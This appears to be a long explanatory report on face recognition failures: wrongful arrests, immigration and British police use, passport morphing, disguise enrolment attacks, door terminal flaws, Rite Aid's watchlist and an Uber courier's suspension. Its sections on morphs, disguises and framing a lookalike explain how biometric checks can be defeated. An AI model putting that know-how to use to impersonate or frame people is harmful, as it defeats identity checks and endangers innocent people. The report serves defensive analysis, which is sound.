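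A face search selects people because they look like the culprit, so any innocent man it selects is a lookalike. The ACLU points out that the usual way of choosing fillers, the other people in the lineup, then makes a mistaken identification more likely. Police pick fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers tend to look less like the culprit than the suspect does. An honest witness with a fairly accurate memory will choose the innocent man for the same reason that the software did.

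The effect of a line-up on the odds of guilt is

odds after = odds before × (chance of a pick if guilty) / (chance of a pick if innocent)

Suppose that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the array, and that the suspect has a 50% probability of guilt before the witness sees it. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, the ratio is 6, and a pick raises the probability of guilt to about 86%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, the ratio is only 1.2, and a pick raises the probability to about 55%. If the probability started at 9%, as in the earlier example of a million-face gallery, the same pick would raise it only to about 11%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often witnesses pick lookalikes found by a face search.

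Conventional safeguards do little to stop a witness from identifying a lookalike. An officer who doesn't know which photograph is the suspect's cannot drop hints, and showing the photographs one at a time discourages witnesses from simply picking the closest. Both are worthwhile, but neither changes how much the suspect looks like the culprit. A witness's confidence isn't much help either. The manager was certain, and she knew the suspect by sight, which would ordinarily make her a better witness than most, but she was wrong.

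Police could fill a photo line-up with people who resemble the culprit as closely as the software's candidate does, but it is more reliable to look for evidence that doesn't depend on a face, such as phone location, payment records or fingerprints. The ACLU says that witnesses wrongly picked the candidate from a photo line-up in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knows of. In several others, an officer confirmed the match by eye, which has the same weakness. Even professional facial examiners were wrong about 30% of the time on average in simulated tasks of this kind, according to the ACLU. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up.

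### Each agency blames the next

In public statements about the suit, every agency has said that the decisive mistake was made elsewhere. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the original version of the suit, also named Bob Gualtieri, the sheriff of Pinellas County. His office runs FACES, a face search system that handles over 8,000 searches a month. By 2022, at least 196 law enforcement agencies could use it, and it held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving licence photographs. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search of a gallery that size would produce about 38 false matches.

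Gualtieri's office rejected the claim. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office said results "are never 'matches'", that the officer had been wrong to find probable cause, and that liability "rests solely" with whoever made that finding. The office called the case "a people problem" and pointed to an agreement that requires Jacksonville Beach to send its officers for training before they use the system.

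Much of this is right, since nothing in the search result required O'Connell to leave the plate readers or the distance out of his application. The training requirement is a weaker answer because O'Connell did not run the search. He asked another agency for help and received an email with a percentage in it. A training rule for the person who runs the search does little for the investigator who acts on the result. Dillon's lawyers say the FACES training materials also leave users to decide whether there is a match, without setting a minimum image quality or explaining how to decide.

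The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose sergeant sent the email, said that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Jacksonville Beach police said that the State Attorney's Office, which receives all warrant requests, alone decides whether to proceed with a warrant. But the prosecutors and the judge depended on what the police chose to put in the application.

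In July, Dillon's lawyers dropped Gualtieri from the suit. The original complaint identified FACES as the system used in Dillon's case. The amended complaint describes a search of "an FRT database" and lists FACES among the systems that the Jacksonville sheriff can use. Almost two years after his arrest, Dillon's complaint thus no longer specified which software had matched him. If the model had been altered, he would not have known whose model to examine.

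### Osorio v. Kilmer and qualified immunity

In November 2026, a Kentucky court considered whether a face recognition match can justify an arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail after Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the town of Florence, used face recognition to identify him as a cheque fraud suspect. Police arrested him in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following year after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

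Kilmer asked the court to dismiss the case and claimed qualified immunity. This doctrine protects American officials from paying damages unless the facts amount to a violation of a constitutional right that was "clearly established" at the time. Courts usually look for earlier decisions similar enough that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. Officers can therefore benefit when a technology is new, because the first people it harms have few earlier cases to cite. Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

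Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit on 6 November. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. The old rule that police must not mislead the judge who issues a warrant may therefore help a plaintiff even where few earlier cases deal with face recognition.

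The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can raise immunity again once both sides have produced evidence. A federal trial judge's decision also does not bind the judge in Florida hearing Dillon's case.

Dillon's case is also harder because O'Connell can argue that the manager's identification gave him more than a face search. The court may have to decide whether a line-up built around the software's candidate counts as corroboration. To assess a misleading warrant application, courts strike out the false statements, add the important facts that the officer knowingly or recklessly left out, and ask whether the corrected application would still have given probable cause. The 300 miles and the regular visits, once added, weigh heavily against the line-up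 identification.

A city cannot claim qualified immunity, which protects individuals, but it is liable only if its own policy, custom or inadequate training caused the violation. Dillon's lawyers have therefore concentrated on the written policy of the Jacksonville Beach police. It requires officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on a search result, but it does not explain what such a determination involves. The lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably read it as permission to hold a line-up, as O'Connell did. Osorio's department also had a rule that treated results only as leads, but in both cases an innocent man was jailed.

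An accused person can raise the same issue earlier, in the criminal case itself. In its *State v. Tolbert brief*, the NACDL, an American association of defence lawyers, supported an Ohio order suppressing evidence. It argued that a face match is not a positive identification, and that police had obtained their search warrant through a detective's false statements. Suppression can help a defendant when police have found evidence against them, but Dillon had nothing to suppress, so his main remedy was to sue for damages afterwards.

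### Reno, Fargo and matches that arrive from outside

A police department's rules may not cover a facial recognition search run by someone else. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank's fraud investigator got her name as a possible match through an alert service and passed it to a detective in a memo. Police arrested her in June 2021, although she lived in Oklahoma and the thefts had taken place in Maryland.

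In September 2023, a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger, a truck driver, after a casino's facial recognition software matched him to a man the casino had banned. According to a lawsuit over the arrest, Killinger had a driving licence and other papers in his own name, but the officer trusted the match over this better evidence and took the papers as signs of a false identity. Killinger spent hours in custody before fingerprints showed who he was.

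Fargo, North Dakota, is being sued over the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom its police mistook for a bank fraud suspect. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in December 2025. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. These records already existed when she was arrested, and she was held so long largely because nobody looked for them.

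Many of the people misidentified in these cases, including Dillon, Lipps, Williams and Jalil Richardson, lived far from the crime. Richardson, from North Carolina, spent nearly three months in custody after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office wrongly linked him to a car theft. He lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), which appears to describe the same case, puts the financial cost at $45,000. Large galleries make such errors more likely because they contain lookalikes from far outside the area an investigator would otherwise have searched. Distance also makes the errors easier to expose, since a lookalike who lives near the crime has a much harder time proving his innocence. This may be why so many of the known cases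 involve people who lived far away.

### Why the counts differ

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, and in June the ACLU counted 15. Timing explains some of the difference, because cases often become public years later. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and the public learned of it in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public. But timing doesn't explain all of the difference, because the press had reported at least ten of the arrests in the ACLU's complaint before March.

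The total also depends on which cases each source counts. Dillon's complaint names 14 people, including Dillon, whom police wrongly arrested. The ACLU's list of places with such cases includes Nevada, where none of those 14 cases arose, so the fifteenth is probably the arrest in Reno. A stricter count might exclude that arrest because a casino ran the search. The list does not include Kentucky, so adding Osorio's case would bring the total to at least 16.

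The complaint also describes Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015 after a search in FACES. The software had given the match a low confidence rating, but an analyst sent Lynch's photograph and criminal history to the officers. He maintained that the match was false. The courts denied him the material he wanted for his challenge to the system, and he was convicted, so a count of known errors does not include him. Such a count also leaves out defendants who plead guilty or never learn that police used face recognition.

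The known cases show how the procedure fails, but these totals don't give an error rate. FACES alone handles roughly 100,000 searches a year, and nobody publishes how many American searches lead to an arrest or how many of those arrests are mistaken.

### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An agent photographs someone's face, or takes their fingerprints without contact, and the app searches government records. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app in 2025 from leaked emails, reported that it uses a system CBP built to check travellers at the border and a collection of about 200 million images. A match can show a person's name, date of birth, nationality and any deportation order.

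At a street stop, agents can't control the photo as they can at a border check, and they often have no passport to look at, so they may be relying on the face search alone to identify somebody. In January 2026, 404 Media reported court testimony about a woman whom agents had detained in Oregon. The agents scanned her face twice, and the app returned two different names, both of them wrong.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, has said that ICE officials told the committee they treat an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, they also said an agent could disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security says the app is lawful, uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration records.

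The Oregon scans, which matched one woman to two other people, show that even a high threshold cannot make a match definitive. The claim about birth certificates is more serious for security. In Dillon's case, the file held contrary evidence that a more careful officer could have used. But if an agent may set aside documents whenever they conflict with the app's result, someone who altered a record or the model would not have to get past any later check.

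### British live facial recognition

The most visible police use of face recognition in Britain is live facial recognition. Cameras on a van or a post scan people walking past and compare them with a watchlist, a gallery that police prepare for the operation. The system reports only matches above a threshold, so most people produce no result. When it raises an alert, an officer compares the pictures and decides whether to stop the person, who is a few metres away and can answer questions.

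The Metropolitan Police in London reported that it scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. The cameras raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false, and the operations led to 962 arrests. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces scanned, or one in 208 alerts. The first figure matters to a passer-by who is on no list, and the second to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. Eight of the ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups, but they fit the pattern NIST has found in much larger tests.

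These figures include only the errors that police noticed. They also leave out wanted people who walked past without an alert, since nobody knows how many there were. A false alert can lead to an unpleasant encounter. Officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, near London Bridge in 2024, and kept asking for his fingerprints after he had shown them identification. He took the force to the High Court. But an error of this kind usually delays the person by minutes, because officers carry out the check before making an arrest.

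British police also search stored pictures, as American forces do, and the record of those searches is worse. In December 2025, the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software used in the Police National Database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Police leaders had earlier raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

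Parliament had passed no law specifically about police facial recognition when the Home Office began consulting on one in December 2025. Forces in England and Wales had relied on common law powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law and their own policies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in part because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The government has continued to expand police use of the technology, and in January 2026 it announced an increase from ten facial recognition vans to fifty.

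### Where a deliberate attack would pass

The sequence in Dillon's case can be used to estimate what would happen to a false match, or a missed one, that somebody had arranged:

| Stage | Deliberate impersonation | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Passes if the victim appears among the candidates | Passes if the culprit drops off the list |
| Officer compares the pictures | Often caught, unless the two people look alike | Passes: the culprit's photograph is not there |
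| Photo line-up | Often caught, with the same exception | Passes, and may implicate a stranger |
| Phone, payment or travel records | Caught, if someone looks and the victim has an alibi | May clear the stranger, but won't reveal the attack |
| Warrant | Caught only if the officer discloses the doubts | The same, for a stranger |

An accidental false match is in one respect more dangerous than many deliberate ones, because the resemblance that causes it can also mislead people. The software took Dillon for the suspect because the two men looked similar, and a witness was then misled by the same similarity. An attacker who wears glasses designed to fool the software, or alters a model to merge two people, can produce a high score between faces that look nothing alike. A detective would have seen at a glance that the altered model was wrong to match Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson. Someone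 who wanted to frame another person would do better to pick a lookalike and use the attack only to raise that person's rank in the search results.

They could also choose someone who lives nearby, has visited the place before and was alone that evening. The evidence that should have cleared Dillon existed because the software happened to match a man on the other side of Florida.

Swapped photographs would cause a different kind of error. If an insider filed the culprit's mugshot under another man's name, the search would return a true match of the face, the officer would see a convincing likeness, and a witness would correctly recognise the culprit in the line-up, but the warrant would name the wrong man. Police should discover the error when they arrest the named man and he does not look like the photograph, or when they take his fingerprints, provided that they treat the discrepancy as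 a reason to doubt the file.

The later stages do almost nothing to stop evasion, because they check only the people the search has found. At a British camera van, a wanted person who defeats the software triggers no alert, so nobody has a reason to look again. An American search without a threshold still returns a list of candidates when the culprit has hidden from the software. Everyone on that list is innocent, and the person who looks most like the culprit may end up in a line-up. A criminal who only wanted to avoid recognition could therefore cause the arrest of somebody like Dillon.

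## Doors and border gates: blended photographs, weak terminals and people locked out

An investigator who receives a false match from a police search has a chance to catch the mistake before arresting anybody. An unattended door or border gate opens within seconds of a match, so most of the checking has to happen at enrolment, when somebody decides which photograph to store under which name.

The software at a gate checks only whether the person in front of the camera looks like the stored photograph, not whether the photograph shows the rightful passport holder or employee. If an intruder's own picture is on file under an employee's name, the intruder can walk in without a disguise. The model correctly matches the intruder to the photograph, the liveness check detects a living person, and a stricter match threshold makes no difference.

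### How two people share one passport

Some passport offices let applicants supply their own photographs, so an applicant can submit a morph, a picture blended from two people's faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, August 2025), guidance published by NIST, traces the idea to a 2014 paper called "The Magic Passport".

Suppose Anna can travel freely and border officers are looking for Beth. They are about the same age and look somewhat alike. They blend their portraits, and Anna applies for a passport with the blended photograph. A clerk who compares it with Anna sees a reasonable likeness, so the office issues a passport in her name. Beth then uses the passport at a border gate, which matches her face to the photograph and looks up Anna's name. Tests for forgery don't detect the fraud, because the passport is genuine.

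The attack works because a match requires two embeddings to be close together, not identical. Suppose that Anna's and Beth's embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. An ideal morph lies halfway between them, and its similarity to each is

1/√2 ≈ 0.71

A new picture never matches an old one perfectly, so Beth might normally score 0.7 against a genuine photograph of herself. She would then score about 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.5, against the morph, and a gate with a threshold of 0.4 would open for both women. Blending in a third person lowers the expected score to 0.7/√3, or 0.40, and a fourth lowers it to 0.35, so the attack works best with two people. These scores are only rough estimates, because ordinary morphing software blends pictures, not embeddings.

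Raising the threshold to 0.6 would stop Beth in this example, but it would also stop more honest travellers, particularly those whose passport photographs are nearly ten years old.

NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing series of tests, reports how often recognition software matches a morph to both of the people in it, with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in 10,000. Mei Ngan of NIST presented the latest findings at a workshop in May 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, leading developers' algorithms miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago, but are still about as easy to fool with a morph. One likely reason is that developers train models to match faces despite changes in age, lighting and pose, and a good morph differs from each person in it by a similar amount. NIST hopes the problem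 will shrink if developers train their models to tell twins apart, which would require using much finer detail.

Border officers have the same difficulty. Someone who knows both people in a blended photograph will often recognise them, but an officer who knows neither sees an unfamiliar face that looks roughly like the traveller. An alert officer would probably notice a blend of a man and a woman. A blend of two people of the same sex, race and age is much harder to detect, and a blend of siblings is harder still.

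Nobody knows how many passports contain morphs. Ngan and Grother cite a few discoveries, including cases in Slovenia and a photomontage that activists got into a passport in 2018, and note that ordinary border and immigration work revealed them. An employer that lets staff upload their own pictures for a door pass is open to the same attack and usually has no border officers to notice it.

### Why unfamiliar morphs defeat some detectors

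A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, looking for traces of blending such as odd edges around the irises, nostrils and lips, or abrupt changes in skin texture. Developers train it on morphs from particular programs, and other programs leave different traces. Ngan and Grother report that accuracy is often very poor on types of morph missing from the training data. Retouching a morph, or printing and rescanning it, can also remove the traces. The attacker has the advantage of choosing a method after the passport office has chosen its detector.

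A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as the picture a border gate has just taken. It usually builds on face recognition and looks for differences in identity, so it depends less on how the attacker made the morph. In the example above, it could flag Beth's score of only 0.5 against a photograph that is supposed to show her. Its accuracy was more consistent across the morphing methods NIST tried.

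Differential detection works best at the gate, where a trusted picture is available, but by then the passport office has already issued the document. An office handling a first-time postal application has nothing to compare the photograph with and must rely on single-image detection. Renewals are easier because the office has earlier photographs of the applicant. It can also search its whole gallery, where a morph may produce high but slightly reduced match scores for two different people.

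### One real morph in 140 alarms

NIST describes a detector by two error rates:

MACER = (morphs that the detector accepts as genuine) / (all morphs)

BSCER = (genuine photographs that the detector flags as morphs) / (all genuine photographs)

Ngan told the workshop that one of the leading differential detectors catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in a hundred, a MACER of about 28% at a BSCER of 1%. How useful this is depends on how many travellers carry morphs. Suppose that there are 100 among a million crossings:

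| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphs | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Genuine photographs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only about one alarm in 140 is real. An officer who investigated 100 alarms would have nearly an even chance of never seeing a morph. At ten minutes per traveller, investigating all the alarms would take about 1,700 hours, and officers would find it hard to stay attentive through so many false ones.

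Ngan and Grother suggest that border agencies reduce the false alarms by skipping the detector for passports from countries where officials take the photograph in person. If half of the million travellers held such passports, there would be about 5,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and the detector would still catch the same 72 morphs. This assumes that those countries' offices are as careful and honest as they appear.

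A passport office can instead set the detector's threshold by the number of cases its staff can review. An office that receives 20,000 applications a day and has time to investigate 60 false alarms could set the false alarm rate (BSCER) at 0.3%, the setting NIST uses in its public rankings. The detector would then miss more morphs than at 1%.

A morph detector at an automatic gate causes extra refusals. The guidance describes operators compensating by making the face match slightly less strict, but a looser match also helps anyone using the borrowed or stolen passport of a person they resemble. An operator cannot tell whether this trade-off makes the gate safer without knowing how common morphs are.

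At the workshop, Ngan suggested running detectors "behind the scenes" and investigating flagged cases later, which avoids this problem. It would not stop Beth at the gate, but it would delay nobody and could give agencies their first estimate of how many morphs are in use.

### Checking a suspected morph

An alarm is only a reason to look more closely. At a border, Ngan and Grother recommend sending the traveller to a second inspection and taking a new, high-quality photograph. If M is the passport picture, X the picture from the gate and Y the new one, the similarity scores should normally fall in this order:

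S(M, X) < S(M, Y) < S(X, Y)

X and Y should match best because the officers took them on the same day. Y should match the passport better than X because it is a clearer picture. If S(M, Y) is still far below the usual score for two photos of the same person, and the passport is only a year or two old, a morph becomes a serious possibility. Ageing could explain the low score if the passport is older, and injury or surgery could explain it however old the passport is.

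Officers can also compare scars, moles and the shape of the ears. Fingerprints or iris images stored in the passport are better evidence because officials usually collect them in person and an applicant has little opportunity to alter them.

Preventing morphs is more reliable than detecting them. If an official takes the photograph, the applicant cannot submit a blended one. Certified photographers, and photo booths that send pictures directly to the passport office, offer some of the same protection with less travel. Booths and phone apps still need spoof detection, because someone could hold a morph up to the camera. A photograph taken in person is also the natural fallback for an applicant whose picture a detector has wrongly flagged, if there is an office within reach.

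### Enrolling in a disguise

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes an enrolment attack that any number of people can use. An insider, such as a student who is allowed to update their own picture, enrols while wearing a calculated disguise. The disguise covers or replaces some of the features the model relies on to tell people apart. Anyone else who later wears an identical disguise looks enough like the stored picture to match it. The researchers needed neither photographs of these people nor access to the model's training data.

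The researchers calculated disguises using one open model and tried them on five others. The disguised faces matched between 52% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the photographs, compared with at most 1.5% for ordinary faces. A system that falsely matches 1.5% of strangers is far too lax for a door, so the highest figures overstate the danger somewhat. The physical tests are more worrying because they included products on sale. The researchers tried the attack on five commercial services and three face-reading devices, and in some cases it succeeded every time, even against devices with a liveness check. They reported their findings to the companies affected.

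A person supervising the enrolment would have a good chance of noticing the disguise. But in a survey for the same paper, users said they were rarely supervised when they enrolled or when they later used the system. Having staff check every new picture before it goes live would be an inexpensive defence. The system could also compare an updated picture with the old one and flag it for a manual check if the similarity score is unusually low.

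Survey respondents also reported ordinary errors. Of the 73 people who had used face recognition, 35 said a system had mistaken them for somebody else at least once, and 59 said one had failed to recognise them. The sample is small and the answers do not give an error rate per use, but they suggest that being refused by a face reader is a common experience.

### Weaknesses in the terminal itself

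An attacker who can get into a door terminal's software may not need to fool anyone at enrolment. Kaspersky (2024), a security company, reported 24 flaws in a face-reading terminal made by ZKTeco. Between them, the flaws could let an attacker steal stored faces, add an unauthorised person to the gallery or take full control of the device. Kaspersky said that nuclear and chemical plants, offices and hospitals use readers of this type. It had warned ZKTeco before publishing, but did not know whether the company had issued fixes.

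The terminals are white-label products, which other companies can sell under their own names. A building manager who read the warning might therefore not realise it applied to the device at their entrance.

Adding a face to the gallery is more dangerous than copying one, because an intruder who has added their own face only has to look at the camera. A thief who steals an employee's picture still has to make the camera accept it. Kaspersky's researchers noted that a printed photograph could work on the terminal they examined, but only with its warmth detection turned off.

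Trend Micro, another security company, had earlier found one terminal that stored users' photographs as ordinary files labelled with their names, and another, made by ZKTeco, that exchanged data with its server without encryption. These are basic computer security failures, and more accurate facial recognition would not fix them.

Many access systems are also reachable over the internet. Tech Monitor reports that a January 2025 search by the security firm Modat found more than 49,000 with faulty settings, many of which anyone could access without a password. Modat's *Doors wide open* describes exposed employee databases, biometric data and logs of who had entered which areas. The total includes some systems that use cards or number plates instead of face recognition, and neither source reports how many of the systems intruders had exploited.

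Kaspersky advises operators to keep terminals on a separate part of the network, replace default passwords and install updates. Operators could also regularly compare each terminal's list of enrolled people with personnel records, which should reveal unauthorised entries.

### Why a leaked face is hard to replace

Companies have already failed to protect much of the face data they store. Trend Micro's *Over 27.8M Records Exposed in BioStar 2 Data Breach* describes an early case, in which the data exposed from a building access product included a million fingerprints, facial recognition data and images, passwords, and entry records. In August 2026, a researcher found more than nine million images in an unprotected database belonging to ClarityCheck, a reverse image search and identity verification service, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*.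 The following month, IDScan confirmed a breach after somebody offered 170 million identity documents for sale (McConvey, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*).

A company can cancel a stolen password in minutes, but people whose face data is stolen cannot change their faces. Changing the model protects against stolen embeddings but not stolen photographs, which work with any model.

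Most people show their faces in public every day, and many have put pictures online. For somebody with a large public presence, a leaked picture may add little. The greater loss is the information stored with it, which can link a face to a name, an employer and the doors it opens. That information would help an intruder choose whom to impersonate.

Strangers can see a face, so a door should not treat it like a password. The door's security has to come from checking that a live person is present and controlling who can change the gallery. Keeping fewer pictures also limits the damage from a breach. McConvey expects the IDScan case to renew debate over whether companies should replace stored images with encrypted vaults or tokens (substitutes that contain no usable picture). Storing only embeddings still leaves some risk, because software can turn an embedding back into a face that matches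 it.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

The better-documented harm to ordinary people at doors comes from systems that wrongly turn them away. Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued the company in December 2023. The agency said the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on them had followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police.

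Rite Aid's trouble began at enrolment, when it told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people, according to an FTC article on the case. Many of the pictures were security camera stills or employees' phone photographs. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

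One picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 Rite Aid shops in five days, from New York to Seattle. Another, which staff in the Bronx had added in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. It accounted for nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that period. With at least 20,000 people on the list, an average entry would account for no more than 0.005%, so this picture produced about 1,000 times as many alerts as expected. Counting the alerts for each picture would have exposed the problem, but the FTC says that Rite Aid did not track false matches.

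Poor image quality probably explains much of this. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* found that models struggle to tell strangers apart when something hides their most distinctive features. Blurring also removes these features, so a blurred picture may resemble many people.

Employees were supposed to check the system's matches. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* mentions an incident from the complaint in which staff told a Black woman to leave and called the police after the system matched her to a white woman with blonde hair, an error they should have seen by glancing at the picture. In another shop, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. CBS News reports that her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught. Some customers had to leave without their medicines.

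According to the FTC, false alerts were more likely in Rite Aid shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the harm partly to where Rite Aid chose to install the system, along with poor pictures and inadequate training.

The FTC held Rite Aid responsible as the deployer. One of its two suppliers had refused to guarantee its product's accuracy or accept responsibility for misidentification, and the FTC says Rite Aid went ahead without asking whether anyone had tested the product. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its shops for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. The announced terms did not include payments to the customers. Rite Aid replied that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, The Record reported.

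Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it, so a person ordered out of a shop could not know that there was a match to dispute. Under the settlement, if Rite Aid ever uses such a system again, it must notify people when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them, and it must investigate complaints and answer them in writing.

An employee with a grudge could also have misused the watchlist by photographing a customer, entering a false accusation and having the person expelled from other branches. There is no report that anyone did this, but the FTC's description of the enrolment process suggests that little would have prevented it.

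### The courier who could not get a review

People who work through an app can lose their income if they fail a face check. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, had delivered food for Uber Eats since November 2019. The app sometimes required a selfie, which Microsoft's software or human reviewers compared with his profile picture. On 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him to say it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Uber later told him that he had failed the face check. He denied sharing the account and asked for a person to look at the photographs. Uber repeated its decision, citing "continued mismatches".

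Uber gave a different explanation after he sued. The Employment Tribunals' July 2022 judgment, *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*, sets out both sides. According to Uber, Manjang had completed 43 checks in less than eight months. He chose the software for 36 and passed every time. Human reviewers handled the other seven and wrongly rejected one selfie, in December 2020. It said four login attempts in late April 2021 triggered the suspension because they suggested that more than one person might be using the account.

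If that is right, people made the mistake, not the software. Manjang's lawyers disputed that account, saying that Uber's records left out some of his photographs and arguing that human reviewers can also be biased against Black faces. The judge refused to dismiss the claim because she could not determine what had happened without fuller evidence. The parties settled before a planned 17-day final hearing, so no court decided the question. In *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, the EHRC, the British equality regulator that helped to fund the case, still attributes his removal to a failed recognition check and an automated process.

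Uber's procedures let couriers choose human review from the start, required three people to examine any selfie that the software rejected, and gave appeals to a separate team. Manjang's complaint never reached the appeals team. It went to support staff who could not see the face-check records and who sent him standard replies. Uber blamed human error, and later told the BBC that its checks include "robust human review" (BBC News, *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*).

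Uber restored Manjang's account on 16 September 2021, four and a half months after suspending him, but did not tell him. Its reviewers had been unable to confirm the December failure because, for privacy reasons, they no longer had access to the selfie. When Uber later recovered the picture, it was dark but probably showed him. Restricting access to old pictures protects people in a breach, but here it also delayed the discovery of the error. Keeping a disputed picture until the appeal is over would address both concerns.

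Nobody was formally held responsible. Uber paid a settlement without admitting liability, according to a slide in EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*. The claim named three Uber companies but not Microsoft.

Uber's rules at the time also made occasional errors costly. A second failed check, however long after the first, led to suspension unless the courier won an appeal. If each check wrongly rejects an honest person with probability p, the chance of at least two failures in n checks is

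1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With 43 checks and an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least two failures is about 7%. For someone the system recognises poorly, with an error rate of 5%, it is about 64%. The formula treats the checks as independent and leaves out any correction by human reviewers, so it does not estimate how many couriers Uber suspended. It does show that a rule of two failures with no time limit will eventually catch many honest people, especially those the system recognises worst.

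### A fallback that an intruder cannot use

Every door that uses facial recognition needs another way in for people it wrongly rejects. At 1,000 entries a day and a false non-match rate of 1%, about ten people a day will need it. Entrance staff will soon see a failed check as routine, reasonably, because nearly all of those people are honest.

An intruder can fail the face check on purpose to reach the fallback. If the fallback is a four-digit code, anyone who has learned a colleague's code can get in, however accurate the face reader is. A border gate has a stronger fallback because an officer can examine the passport, question the traveller and, for some passports, check a fingerprint. These extra checks make it harder for an impostor to get through and may delay an honest traveller by only a few minutes.

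An office can do something similar by having a receptionist compare the visitor with a photograph from the personnel file. That photograph should come from a separate system that the door terminal cannot change. Otherwise, if an intruder had replaced the picture in the terminal, the receptionist would see the same false picture.

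## Hiring: manipulable video scores and applicants with false faces

In a remote job interview, the applicant controls the camera, the lighting, the background and the computer that sends the video, whereas at an office door or border gate the operator controls the camera and lighting. Some employers use face software to score an applicant's personality or suitability (face analysis), and others use it to check that applicants are who they claim to be (verification). A bookshelf or a brighter lamp may be enough to change a personality score, but an impostor needs a false face or a false document to pass an identity check.

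### The Retorio test

In 2021, reporters at the Bavarian public broadcaster tested hiring software from Retorio, a start-up in Munich. The software analyses an applicant's voice, language, gestures and facial expressions to score the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood).

Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the reporters made several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. An actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, with the same words and manner each time. Video producers also digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people. The digital changes are the better evidence, because even a careful actress never repeats a performance exactly.

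Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports the direction of the main changes, without the scores:

| Change | Person in the video | Effect on the personality score |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf | White actress | Much less neurotic |
| Darker picture | Black woman | Less agreeable and more neurotic |
| Bookshelf or art in the background | Asian man | Much more conscientious and much less neurotic |

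Changes to the sound had little effect, although Retorio says the software also analyses the voice.

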